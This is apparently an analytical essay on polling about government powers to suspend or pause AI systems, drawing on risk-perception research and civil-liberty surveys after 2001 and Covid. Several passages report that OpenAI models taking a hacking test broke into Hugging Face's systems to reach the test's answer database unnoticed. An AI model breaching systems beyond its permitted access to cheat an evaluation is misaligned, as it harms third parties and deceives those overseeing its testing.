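Overall support was stable, apart from a seven-point fall for the weapons treaty. The change from polling registered voters to polling all adults could explain some of the small differences. But the parties switched places on testing before use, with support rising from 76% to 84% among Republicans and falling from 88% to 81% among Democrats. This may be because Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president in the meantime, and people are warier of giving powers to a government run by the other party.

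The consultations do not show whether the arguments changed anyone's support. The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, has no question about support before the arguments, so there is no baseline. A better test would give half the sample the proposals without arguments and compare support between the two halves.

On testing before use, 60% of respondents found it convincing that so much caution would cost money, slow innovation and give up some of AI's benefits, and 69% found it convincing that federal officials would gain too much power. Yet 79% ended up in favour, so at least 39% found the cost argument convincing and still supported the proposal. These ratings deserve some caution because many people seem to find almost any argument convincing, and 77% to 84% also found each argument in favour convincing. The "very convincing" ratings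 separate the two sides more clearly, at 33% to 47% for each argument for testing and 19% to 25% for each argument against it.

Two of the objections apply closely to emergency orders. The first, part of the argument about costs that 60% found convincing, was that the government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem. An official who acts on a forecast of danger would immediately face this objection. The second, which 66% found convincing, was that an agency with reason to suspect a company should make its case to a judge instead of relying on the disclosure of training data. Support for disclosure was still 74%, but an emergency power that bypasses the courts would have to overcome the same objection with much more at stake for the company.

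Support for safety testing was high whether people heard brief arguments or a longer debate. After a sentence or two from each side, 71% of AI Policy Institute respondents supported a bill requiring safety tests before release and 13% opposed it, which is 85% support among those with an opinion. After ten arguments in the Maryland consultation, where almost everyone gave an answer, support for testing was 80% on the same basis. The proposals and samples differ, so the five-point gap may not be meaningful, but there is no sign that support collapses as people hear more.

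### Stopping one system and pausing them all

A question about stopping a "harmful product" implies that respondents would lose nothing worth having, and the product is probably someone else's. A pause would mean giving up things many people want, such as medical discoveries and a lead over China. If this explanation is right, support for an emergency power is high mainly because the questions make it seem to have no downside.

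The alternative explanation is that a pause is a different policy. Someone could oppose a pause even if it cost nothing, because she thinks it punishes careful companies or that China would ignore it, and still support switching off one dangerous model.

Part of the 38-point gap between support for an off switch (86%) and support for a pause (48%) comes from question format rather than stated costs or alternatives. The off-switch question asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while the pause question made them choose between two options. Leaving out the undecided, support was 93% and 61%, a gap of 32 points. If the 16-point difference between the AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree statements and its forced choices is any guide, format could account for roughly half of that 32-point gap.

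Questions that state a downside of a milder policy favour the second explanation. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose careful development of AI, to manage the risks, over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026 most voters also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. If mentioning a downside were enough to put people off, careful development should have lost as much support as a pause did. However, the Fox News question did not state that being careful would mean losing to China, and many respondents may have assumed that America could be careful and still stay ahead.

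Politico stated that drawback more directly when Public First repeated its survey in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. A separate question asked whether respondents would accept their country falling behind others on AI in return for a safer approach. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the poll, reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would. In Britain, about as many people accepted falling behind as wanted a pause, so the prospect does not seem to frighten many British supporters of a pause, perhaps because Britain isn't in the lead.

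Americans who voted for Trump are more worried about losing ground to other countries. Almost half of them thought the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report. They favoured a pause in AI development by only 44% to 40%, whereas Harris voters favoured one by 58% to 28%. That 14-point gap in support is much wider than the 5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on the off switch. AP-NORC also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important. This is the best evidence that concern about costs lowers support for a pause, because the group most concerned about them is also less keen on one.

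Young people fit the cost explanation less well. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less likely than older voters to want an off switch, yet Fox News found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace, and AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those over 60. If a pause differed from an off switch only in having higher costs, young people should be less supportive of both. They may want the industry to slow down without losing the tools they already use. But the AI Policy Institute found young people less worried about AI in general, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow age, so the pattern may reflect differences between panels.

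Differences in the policies and in the options offered probably explain more of the gap than cost does. Cost could still matter for emergency powers, because a suspension takes away something people rely on today, while a pause withholds models that nobody has used yet. People tend to resent losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, so an order against a popular chatbot could feel like a greater loss to the public than a pause, even though it is a far smaller step. The surveys on harmful products would not have detected this effect.

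### The tool on the respondent's own desk

No published poll seems to have measured whether people would accept an order cutting off an AI tool they use at work. The closest evidence is indirect. In Politico's six-country survey, according to Magyar Nemzet, a third of respondents had never or only very rarely used AI software, so an order would have little direct effect on them. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, argues that fear of AI has grown faster than experience with it, because most people know AI through warnings about the future and not through its benefits. If he is right, support for restrictions should decline as more people depend on AI.

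But some AI users also want restraint. About half of respondents in the six countries chose a pause, so even if every non-user did, about one in six respondents must have been a user who chose it too. The Los Angeles Times quotes Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests and is frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating it. Regulation in general is easy for users to support, though, and she might feel differently about losing her AI assistant in the middle of term.

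Workers also have mixed interests. CBS News reports that more workers expect AI to make their own job easier than harder, but they tend to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. People who want the government to restrict AI are especially worried about jobs. A suspension might bring some relief as well as inconvenience to an employee who fears replacement, so it is hard to guess how heavy users would react.

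The Maryland proposal on audits comes closest to an order against a system already in use. It would let the government examine AI programs that make important decisions about people, and require the company to fix any faults and distribute the repaired version. Support was high, at 78% in 2025, but the proposal resembles a recall for repair, in which customers keep the product. Banks, insurers and public agencies also use these programs on people, so respondents were more likely to imagine themselves as victims of a faulty system than as its users. They had just read ten arguments about testing, but none specifically about audits.

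Pollsters could cheaply measure how stating a suspension's length and scope changes support. They could ask one random half of a sample whether the government should be able to suspend a dangerous AI system, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that the suspension would last 30 days and cover the tools they use at work. Suppose the added information lowered support from 86% to 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 95% confidence level, each half of a simple random sample would need about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.76 × 0.24)/0.10², or 237 people. Weighting as heavy as the AI Policy Institute's would raise that to about 440 per half, or 880 in total, fewer than the 1,007 voters it interviewed in June.

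## How unfamiliar risks affect support

Few people have seen an AI system do anything dangerous, so their opinion of an order to stop one depends partly on how they picture the danger. Psychologists who study risk have found that demand for regulation depends more on dread, a gut fear of catastrophic harm, than on unfamiliarity. A common assumption, though, is that people fear what they don't understand. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, for example, lists uncertainty among the causes of fear and uses it to explain "widespread fear of new technologies". If unfamiliarity were the main cause, support for emergency powers would probably fade as people got used to AI.

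### Dread and the unknown

The distinction between dread and unfamiliarity comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from data on risks and benefits which risks society already accepted. He concluded that, when the benefits are equal, people tolerate roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues doubted some of his assumptions, so in 1978 they published a study that asked people directly.

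Respondents rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine characteristics. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, whether it is new, whether skill can prevent harm, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, reduced the nine characteristics to two dimensions.

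Dread risk is high when people see a hazard as catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. Later studies also included lack of control and an unequal distribution of benefits and risks. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, its effects are delayed or invisible, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought this research to a wider scientific readership.

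A hazard can score high on one dimension and low on the other. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a chapter from the early 1980s, give examples of each combination:

| | Not dreaded | Dreaded |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | Bicycles, cars, power mowers, recreational boating | Coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation |
| Poorly understood | Microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, orbiting satellites |

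AI could belong in more than one of these groups. A writing assistant that someone chooses to use every day resembles the microwave ovens of that time, which people found mysterious but did not much fear. An AI agent that might escape its developer's control is closer to a nuclear reactor. Someone who answers a poll with such an agent in mind may be surprised to find that the order also applies to her writing assistant.

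People may also judge a new hazard by what it reminds them of. Slovic and his colleagues cite the psychologists Johnson and Tversky, who suggested that much of the argument over nuclear power might stem from its similarity to nuclear war. Campaigners who compare AI to nuclear weapons may lead people to feel some of the same dread about AI, whether or not the comparison is sound.

### Which fear goes with demand for regulation

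Slovic and colleagues found that a hazard's position on the two dimensions predicted laypeople's attitudes to regulating it quite well, and that dread was the more important dimension. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation to do so.

The finding held when *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online in August 2013. The original respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands, while the new ones were a more varied group of Americans. The ranking of risks had barely changed, and the same two dimensions explained it, but dread had more influence than in the 1970s. Whether people chose the risk and whether they could control it now contributed more to dread. Both matter for the worst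 AI risks, because people cannot opt out of an attack by someone else's AI agent the way they can decline to use a chatbot.

In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber asked 83 people to rate the riskiness of 30 items. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest, followed by nuclear power, firefighting, smoking and police work. Of these five, only nuclear power is hard to understand. The sample is too small for the exact order to be reliable, but a technology clearly does not have to be hard to understand to seem dangerous.

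All these results compare hazards with one another. They explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not necessarily why one person fears nuclear power more than her neighbour does, and the number of people who support a policy depends on such differences between people. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein examined these differences by reanalysing the ratings of 95 laypeople one hazard at a time. People who thought a hazard riskier than others did also tended to want more done about it, with an average correlation of 0.43. For 22 of the 30 hazards, people who expected accidents to be fatal also tended to rate the risk higher. But how new or poorly understood a person thought a hazard was had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was.

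The researchers describe the evidence for their theory at the level of individuals as modest. A separate team, Gardner and colleagues, found many of the expected relationships in a survey of 367 people about nuclear power. To capture strong differences of opinion, they recruited nuclear engineers and members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

Unfamiliarity matters more once something has gone wrong. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society that similar or worse accidents could follow. Across 30 hazards, the answers correlated 0.71 with unknown risk, which accounts for about 50% of the variation between hazards, and 0.58 with dread, which accounts for about 34%. When a car skids on ice, people learn nothing new about cars, but a small failure in a poorly understood technology suggests that nobody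 has it under control. The intrusion into Hugging Face, which killed nobody, could affect opinion in the same way.

### A seven-country experiment on AI rules

The most detailed evidence on unpredictability and AI comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026), by two political scientists at Swedish universities. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents came from the online panels of the survey company Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education.

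Respondents first answered general questions. They rated whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). They also said how predictable they thought AI's consequences for society were, and how far they agreed that AI needs regulation.

The conjoint experiment came next. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks in that area. Three features of the proposals varied at random:

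- the purpose, which was either to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation;
- the authors of the regulation, who were either government authorities or technology firms;
- the level, which was either national or international.

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated both. Across all seven countries, a safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points. Being written by a government and being set at the international level each raised it by about 3 points.

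The 12.5 points understate how often people chose safety over another purpose. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Safety proposals won about 56% of the time overall. If they won half of the matched pairs, they must have won about (0.5625 − 0.43 × 0.5)/0.57, or 61%, of the rest. By the same calculation, proposals written by government won only about 52% or 53% of the time against those written by technology firms. British surveys found near-unanimous support for letting regulators stop harmful products, but their respondents did not have to choose between regulators and companies.

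| Country | Support for regulating AI, out of 7 | Safety over innovation | Preferred authors | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically clear | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
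| South Africa | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

People can want AI regulated without putting safety ahead of innovation. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. A respondent could want the state to direct AI without slowing it down.

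Lundgren and Tallberg then compared people who called AI's consequences unpredictable with people who called them predictable, leaving out those who chose the middle of the scale. Those who found AI unpredictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. The same was true of people who saw AI as a risk and people who expected AI to affect them badly in all three areas. Seeing AI as a risk made little difference to who respondents thought should write the rules, or at what level.

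This fits the idea that uncertainty makes people cautious, but does not prove it. The study randomly varied the proposals, not the respondents' beliefs, so people who find AI unpredictable may differ from others in many ways. They probably also see AI as riskier, and because the study compares the groups on one belief at a time, it cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of fear. Given Slovic's findings, fear probably accounts for much of the difference. A person can also find AI predictable but not safe, for example if she is quite certain that it will cost her her job.

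### Researchers and the public

If unfamiliarity were the main source of support, people who know the technology best should want the least regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults with 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In May 2024, both groups answered questions about AI systems that can feel and perceive the world from their own point of view, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain. Both groups thought it unlikely that any such system existed, with a median estimate of 5% among the public and 1% among researchers.

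| Statement | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate such systems immediately | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should ban them | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
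| Governments should never regulate them | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |
| They are more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

Each respondent saw a random seven of fourteen such statements, so only about 410 members of the public and 290 researchers answered each one. The 25-point gap over immediate regulation therefore has a margin of error of about 7 points and is much too large to be due to chance.

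The researchers were even more likely than the public to reject the idea that governments should never regulate. They seem to have disagreed mainly about timing. Officials use emergency powers before all the evidence is in, so specialists might be the hardest people to persuade that an order is justified. However, the researchers were answering questions about rules for a technology they thought did not exist yet, and many might react faster to a working system that had just attacked a hospital.

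The gap may also have causes other than knowledge. A ban would interfere with researchers' work, and people seldom welcome restrictions on their own profession. Specialists may also mean something different by risk. Slovic and colleagues found that experts based their risk ratings mostly on expected deaths per year, while laypeople also considered things like the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Laypeople's estimates of deaths were somewhat similar to the experts', so the two groups can know similar facts and still disagree about how dangerous something is.

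Lundgren and Tallberg found a comparable difference in a much broader elite. Among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than among respondents with none of these. But their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger, so they seem to want both less caution and a stronger state. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, so it deserves less confidence than the results on risk and unpredictability.

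The survey on AI with feelings is only indirect evidence about emergency powers. It asked about a hypothetical kind of AI, which people might want to regulate to protect it from suffering rather than to protect themselves from it. Regulation could also mean requiring a system to be registered, which is far milder than switching it off. The survey's question about a government ban is closer to switching a system off, and only 31% of the public agreed with a ban. The results are more than two years old and predate the incidents of 2026.

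### Caution or doubt

Not knowing what an AI system might do can raise or lower support for emergency powers. Some people may want to stop the system until experts understand it, because a mistake could be irreversible. Others may doubt that there is any danger because nobody can show them one, which resembles the objection in the Maryland consultation that governments should wait for clear evidence of a problem.

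Evidence on AI rules in general suggests that people respond to unfamiliar risks with caution. People who find AI unpredictable care more about safety. Two thirds of Americans wanted immediate regulation of AI systems with feelings, although they thought it unlikely that any existed. The public also put the chance that such systems will never exist higher than researchers did (a median of 25% against 10%), so people wanted rules despite considerable doubt.

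Doubt may still have some effect on support. In the seven-country survey, people at the midpoint between seeing AI as an opportunity and as a risk had about half the odds of agreeing that AI needs regulation as people who saw it as an opportunity, after allowing for age, education, income and several other factors. People who saw AI as a risk had odds about 1.7 times as high as those who saw an opportunity.

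The midpoint is hard to interpret. People who think AI is both a great opportunity and a great risk would also choose it, but they would probably want regulation, so the low support among those who chose it suggests that many had no strong view. Some respondents may also have clicked the middle of every scale without reading, since about 39% failed the survey's attention check. With these caveats, the result suggests that people without a clear picture of AI's dangers are less keen than enthusiasts to see governments act.

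Caution also seems to increase support for rules more than support for stopping something. A ban on AI with feelings had less than half as much support as immediate regulation of it. An emergency order is temporary and deals with one system, so it should be more popular than a permanent ban on a whole kind of AI. But a minister who justified an order only by saying that nobody understands the system would be relying on the weaker of Slovic's two dimensions. She would probably win more support by accurately describing how people could get hurt.

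### Using AI oneself

Direct evidence on how using AI changes support for emergency powers seems to be lacking. Lundgren and Tallberg tested respondents' knowledge of AI rather than their use of it. They asked three factual questions, such as which of several companies works on AI, and 23% of respondents answered all three correctly. These respondents supported regulation more than the rest did, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, and leaned more towards government over technology firms. Their preference for safety over innovation was about the same.

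This counts against the idea that support for regulation comes mainly from ignorance, as does the finding that better-educated people supported regulation more. But people can recognise an AI company's name without having used a chatbot, so these results are weak evidence of how using AI affects support for regulation.

Using AI might affect people's sense of risk differently from knowing about it. Regular users choose to take the risk and have some sense of control over the program, both of which should reduce dread. They also benefit from using it. According to Slovic and colleagues, some people tend to see highly beneficial activities as low in risk, while others see activities as both beneficial and risky. People in the first group may come to see an AI assistant as safe simply because it is useful. In the seven-country experiment, people who expected AI to affect them positively were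 also less concerned with safety, including at work.

Support for regulation was about 0.6 points higher among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 34, who probably use AI more. This is consistent with unfamiliarity increasing support, but age is a poor stand-in for use because older people may be more cautious about new things in general. The results by occupation count against a large effect. Professionals and managers probably use AI at work more than manual workers do, but they supported regulation at least as much.

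A familiar product can also carry an unfamiliar danger. Using a chatbot to write emails for years teaches a person little about whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power station. Regular users know the benefits from experience but have to rely on others to tell them about the danger, so they may at first be more sceptical of a government suspension than non-users, even if they agree that governments should regulate AI.

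## What an incident does to support

Frightening events make people more willing to accept emergency measures, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from large surveys on giving up rights for safety, conducted after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. There is much less evidence on AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been a natural test, but no pollster seems to have asked the same question about a power to stop AI before and after it.

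### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face while taking an internal test of their hacking skills. Nairametrics reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable, unreleased model. The models combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems to reach a database that held the answers to the test. Neither company knew about the break-in at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

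The break-in harmed a company's servers but no identifiable person. Most Americans had probably never used Hugging Face, so any effect on their opinions must have come through the news.

### Polls before and after July 2026

To measure the effect of an incident, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare. YouGov updates two of the few such series twice a year. One covers workers' fear of automation and the other covers whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither concerns government powers.

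Reuters and Ipsos have polled Americans on AI's effect on society since March 2026. The Straits Times reports that 39% called it negative in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. That poll covered 1,277 adults with a margin of error of 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. If August's margin was similar, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls also came after the disclosure, so the rise cannot measure the first reaction to it.

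Opinion had been souring for months before the break-in:

- Among employed Americans, the share concerned that AI could make their job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026).
- The share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026).
- Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in the same Gallup series. The article appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so Gallup probably did most or all of its interviews before it.
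- Trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026).

A fair comparison has to allow for this trend. If the share who see more harm than good was rising by about 8 points a year, polls in May and September would differ by nearly 3 points even without an incident.

CBS News and YouGov had also polled 2,064 adults in May, four months before their September survey. Both polls asked the same question about jobs, and CBS News describes concern about jobs in both as long-standing. The margins of error were 2.7 and 2.5 points, so a change of less than about 3.7 points between the polls could be due to chance. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May two thirds said government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI. In September, more people wanted the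 government to restrict AI than to promote it. Both results suggest unease, but they do not form a trend because the questions on government were different.

Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier still. In October, 57% of Americans told Ipsos that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A few weeks earlier, the Reuters/Ipsos poll had found 39% negative and 11% positive. The gap is more likely to reflect how many people took a side than a surge in both hostility and enthusiasm within a month. About half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas almost everyone in the October poll chose a side.

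Even a clear rise in support would be hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident. In September, major AI companies called for slower development, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the best baseline. The centre asked a probability-based panel the same core questions about AI twice in 2026, surveying 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second round closed two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Another week of interviewing would have let researchers compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, leaving little time for other events to affect the results. A third round could still show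 how far opinion has moved since July, though it couldn't separate the disclosure's effect from other causes.

Support for an off switch was already 86% in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which makes the poll a weak baseline for detecting an increase after an incident. An incident that persuaded a quarter of the remaining 14% would raise support by 3.5 points, less than the margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between two such polls. Support was lower on the institute's forced-choice questions about oversight, which leaves more room to detect an effect.

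There are also reasons to expect a small effect. People already feared something like this. In 2025, nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). In October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger on the list, The Pulse of NH reports, but there seems to be no earlier result to compare this with. AI was also a low priority for voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked it last of 13 issues.

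### After the attacks of September 2001

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, studied how willing Americans were to give up rights for safety after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Between November 2001 and January 2002, interviewers telephoned 1,488 randomly selected people and asked them to choose between protecting a civil liberty and a security measure that would limit it. The margin of error was 2.7 points, according to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002).

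Although 84% of respondents were concerned about another attack, nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers at the expense of constitutional protections. Their views varied widely by measure. Of the respondents, 92% opposed investigating non-violent protesters, 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant, and 53% opposed detaining suspects indefinitely. But 54% supported a national identity card, and 71% wanted to make membership of a terrorist organisation a crime.

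Davis analysed the surveys further in a book for the Russell Sage Foundation and found that more fearful people sided with civil liberties less often. People who were very concerned about another attack on the country did so 53% of the time, compared with 69% for people who were not very concerned. After allowing for trust in government, ideology, age, race and other factors, support for civil liberties was 4.7 points lower for each step up the four-point scale of concern.

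People gave up rights mainly because they feared for the country. Davis also measured worries about personal risks such as flying, opening mail and being in crowds, and these lowered support for civil liberties by only 1.3 points per step, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

African Americans sided with civil liberties 67% of the time, compared with 58% among white people and 54% among Latinos. Davis and Silver suggest that African Americans' resistance may reflect a long struggle for rights. People aged 18 to 24 sided with civil liberties 69% of the time and those aged 60 and over 51%. A similar age gap appears with AI, where voters under 35 are the least supportive of an off switch. Liberals chose civil liberties more often than conservatives, but both did so less often when they were more concerned about another attack. Davis estimated that extreme liberals chose civil liberties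 74% of the time if they were not at all concerned and 64% if they were very concerned, while the figures for extreme conservatives were 66% and 50%.

The researchers surveyed some of the same people again in early 2003 and in the second half of 2004, adding new respondents each time. Acceptance of restrictions fell slowly and unevenly. The share siding with civil liberties on most questions rose from 61% to 65% over almost three years. Opposition to indefinite detention of non-citizens rose from 51% to about 61%, while opposition to identity cards fell slightly. Only 349 of the original respondents still took part in 2004, but the new respondents gave broadly similar answers.

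The share of people concerned about another attack fell only from 85% at first to 80% in 2004, and changes in a person's fear did not predict changes in their answers. Trust in government did fall, and between 2003 and 2004 people who lost trust tended to move towards favouring civil liberties. According to the publisher's summary of Davis's *Negative Liberty*, even extreme threats don't persuade Americans to give up their liberties permanently if they lack faith in government.

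Opinion of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 to expand surveillance powers, was steadier. In 2003, 62% thought it would increase their security, and in 2004, 58% did. Over the same period, the share who thought it would reduce their civil liberties rose from 40% to 46%. People may therefore continue to see a power created in the weeks after an incident as useful, while becoming more worried about its effect on their civil liberties.

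Davis and Silver had not asked their questions before the attacks, so their results don't show how much the attacks changed opinion. Polls after an earlier attack give a rough idea. In April 1995, the month a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, 53% of Americans with an opinion thought the average person would need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Another pollster asked the same question in March 1996, and the share was 32%. The 21-point drop is far too large to be due to chance, though the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people. The share personally willing to give up some liberties was almost the same in April 1995 and August 1996, at 57% and 58%, but the second poll came just after a bombing at the Atlanta Olympics.

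### During the Covid-19 pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses two online surveys with about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. The larger survey covered roughly 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from March 2020 to January 2021. The smaller covered 13,352 people in seven countries in March and April 2020.

At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" for the health of society. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. These figures look much higher than those of Davis and Silver, but the format probably explains some of the difference. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement that mentioned the benefit of giving up rights, which encourages people to agree, whereas Davis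 and Silver made them choose. In a separate test, however, Alsan and colleagues found that the answers correlated with whether people would have the researchers donate $1,000 to civil liberties groups or promote petitions against lockdowns.

In Alsan and colleagues' model, person *i* is willing to give up liberty *j* when the risk they perceive, R_i, exceeds their threshold for that liberty, c_ij, so the share of people willing is Pr(R_i > c_ij). An incident can raise acceptance by increasing the perceived risk or by lowering the threshold. The researchers did not try to separate these two effects.

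Worried people may differ from calm people in many other ways, so the researchers looked for sources of worry unrelated to a respondent's personality or politics. The first was the weekly change in Covid deaths in each region, after allowing for lockdowns, earlier deaths and opinions of the government's performance. They measured worry in standard deviations, one of which is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five in six people.

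| Measure | Willing on average | Effect of one standard deviation more worry |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one's own rights | 75% | +10.5 points |
| Relax privacy protections | 57% | +12.9 points |
| Let the government control the media | 61% | +17.4 points |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 57% | +22.9 points |

The second source of worry was an experiment. Half of the respondents outside China read a few screens about how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. Alsan and colleagues estimated that one standard deviation more worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 points and interest in downloading a contact-tracing app by 22 points. However, the material raised worry by only 0.13 of a standard deviation, so it increased willingness to sacrifice rights by about 2 points and interest in the app by about 3.

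The researchers also asked how effective a policy had to be for people to accept it. People who had not seen the frightening material said, on average, that government tracking of infected people's phones would have to save at least 49 of every 100 lives that Covid would otherwise take. An increase in worry of one standard deviation lowered that minimum by 11 lives. Pollsters could ask a similar question about AI, such as how likely a disaster must be before a minister may switch a system off.

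Poorer and less powerful people were again less willing to sacrifice rights. Willingness was 14 points lower in the bottom quarter of incomes than in the top quarter, 7 points lower among people without a degree than among those with one, and 8 points lower among Black Americans than among white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were also less willing. Unlike in 2001, Democrats were much more willing than Republicans to give up rights. People's politics seem to affect which dangers they take seriously as well as how much they value liberty.

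Acceptance fell fairly quickly, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation (roughly 9 percentage points) between the end of March and mid-June 2020, while cases and worry also fell. An early version of *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* describes a gradual decline followed by a plateau. The relationship between worry and acceptance remained about as strong as before, so people who stayed worried were still willing to make sacrifices. After 2001, by contrast, concern about another attack stayed high while acceptance fell along with trust.

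### From terrorism and disease to AI

The finding that fear for the country affects support more than fear for oneself does probably applies to AI, so an incident could raise support for emergency powers even if it injured nobody. Many Americans who accepted restrictions after the 2001 attacks lived far from New York and Washington.

A break-in at a company's database would probably have a smaller effect on acceptance than the attacks, which killed thousands of people in one morning, or Covid, which caused new deaths every week in places that respondents knew. If such a break-in raised worry by a quarter of a standard deviation, about twice as much as the pandemic experiment did, the Covid estimates would imply a rise of only 3 or 4 points in acceptance. An attack by an AI agent that shut down a hospital would be much closer to the emergencies that researchers have studied.

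People would also be giving up something different. In 2001 and 2020 respondents considered limits on their own privacy, speech or movement, whereas an order against an AI system falls first on a company, and many people would lose nothing. In the terms of Alsan and colleagues, most people's threshold for supporting an off switch is probably so low that they had crossed it before July 2026, so an incident would add little support. It might add more support for harsher measures, such as a long suspension of a popular chatbot or a shutdown without a judge's approval, because fewer people already accept those. People who depend on AI at work are closer to the respondents of 2001 and 2020, because they would lose something themselves.

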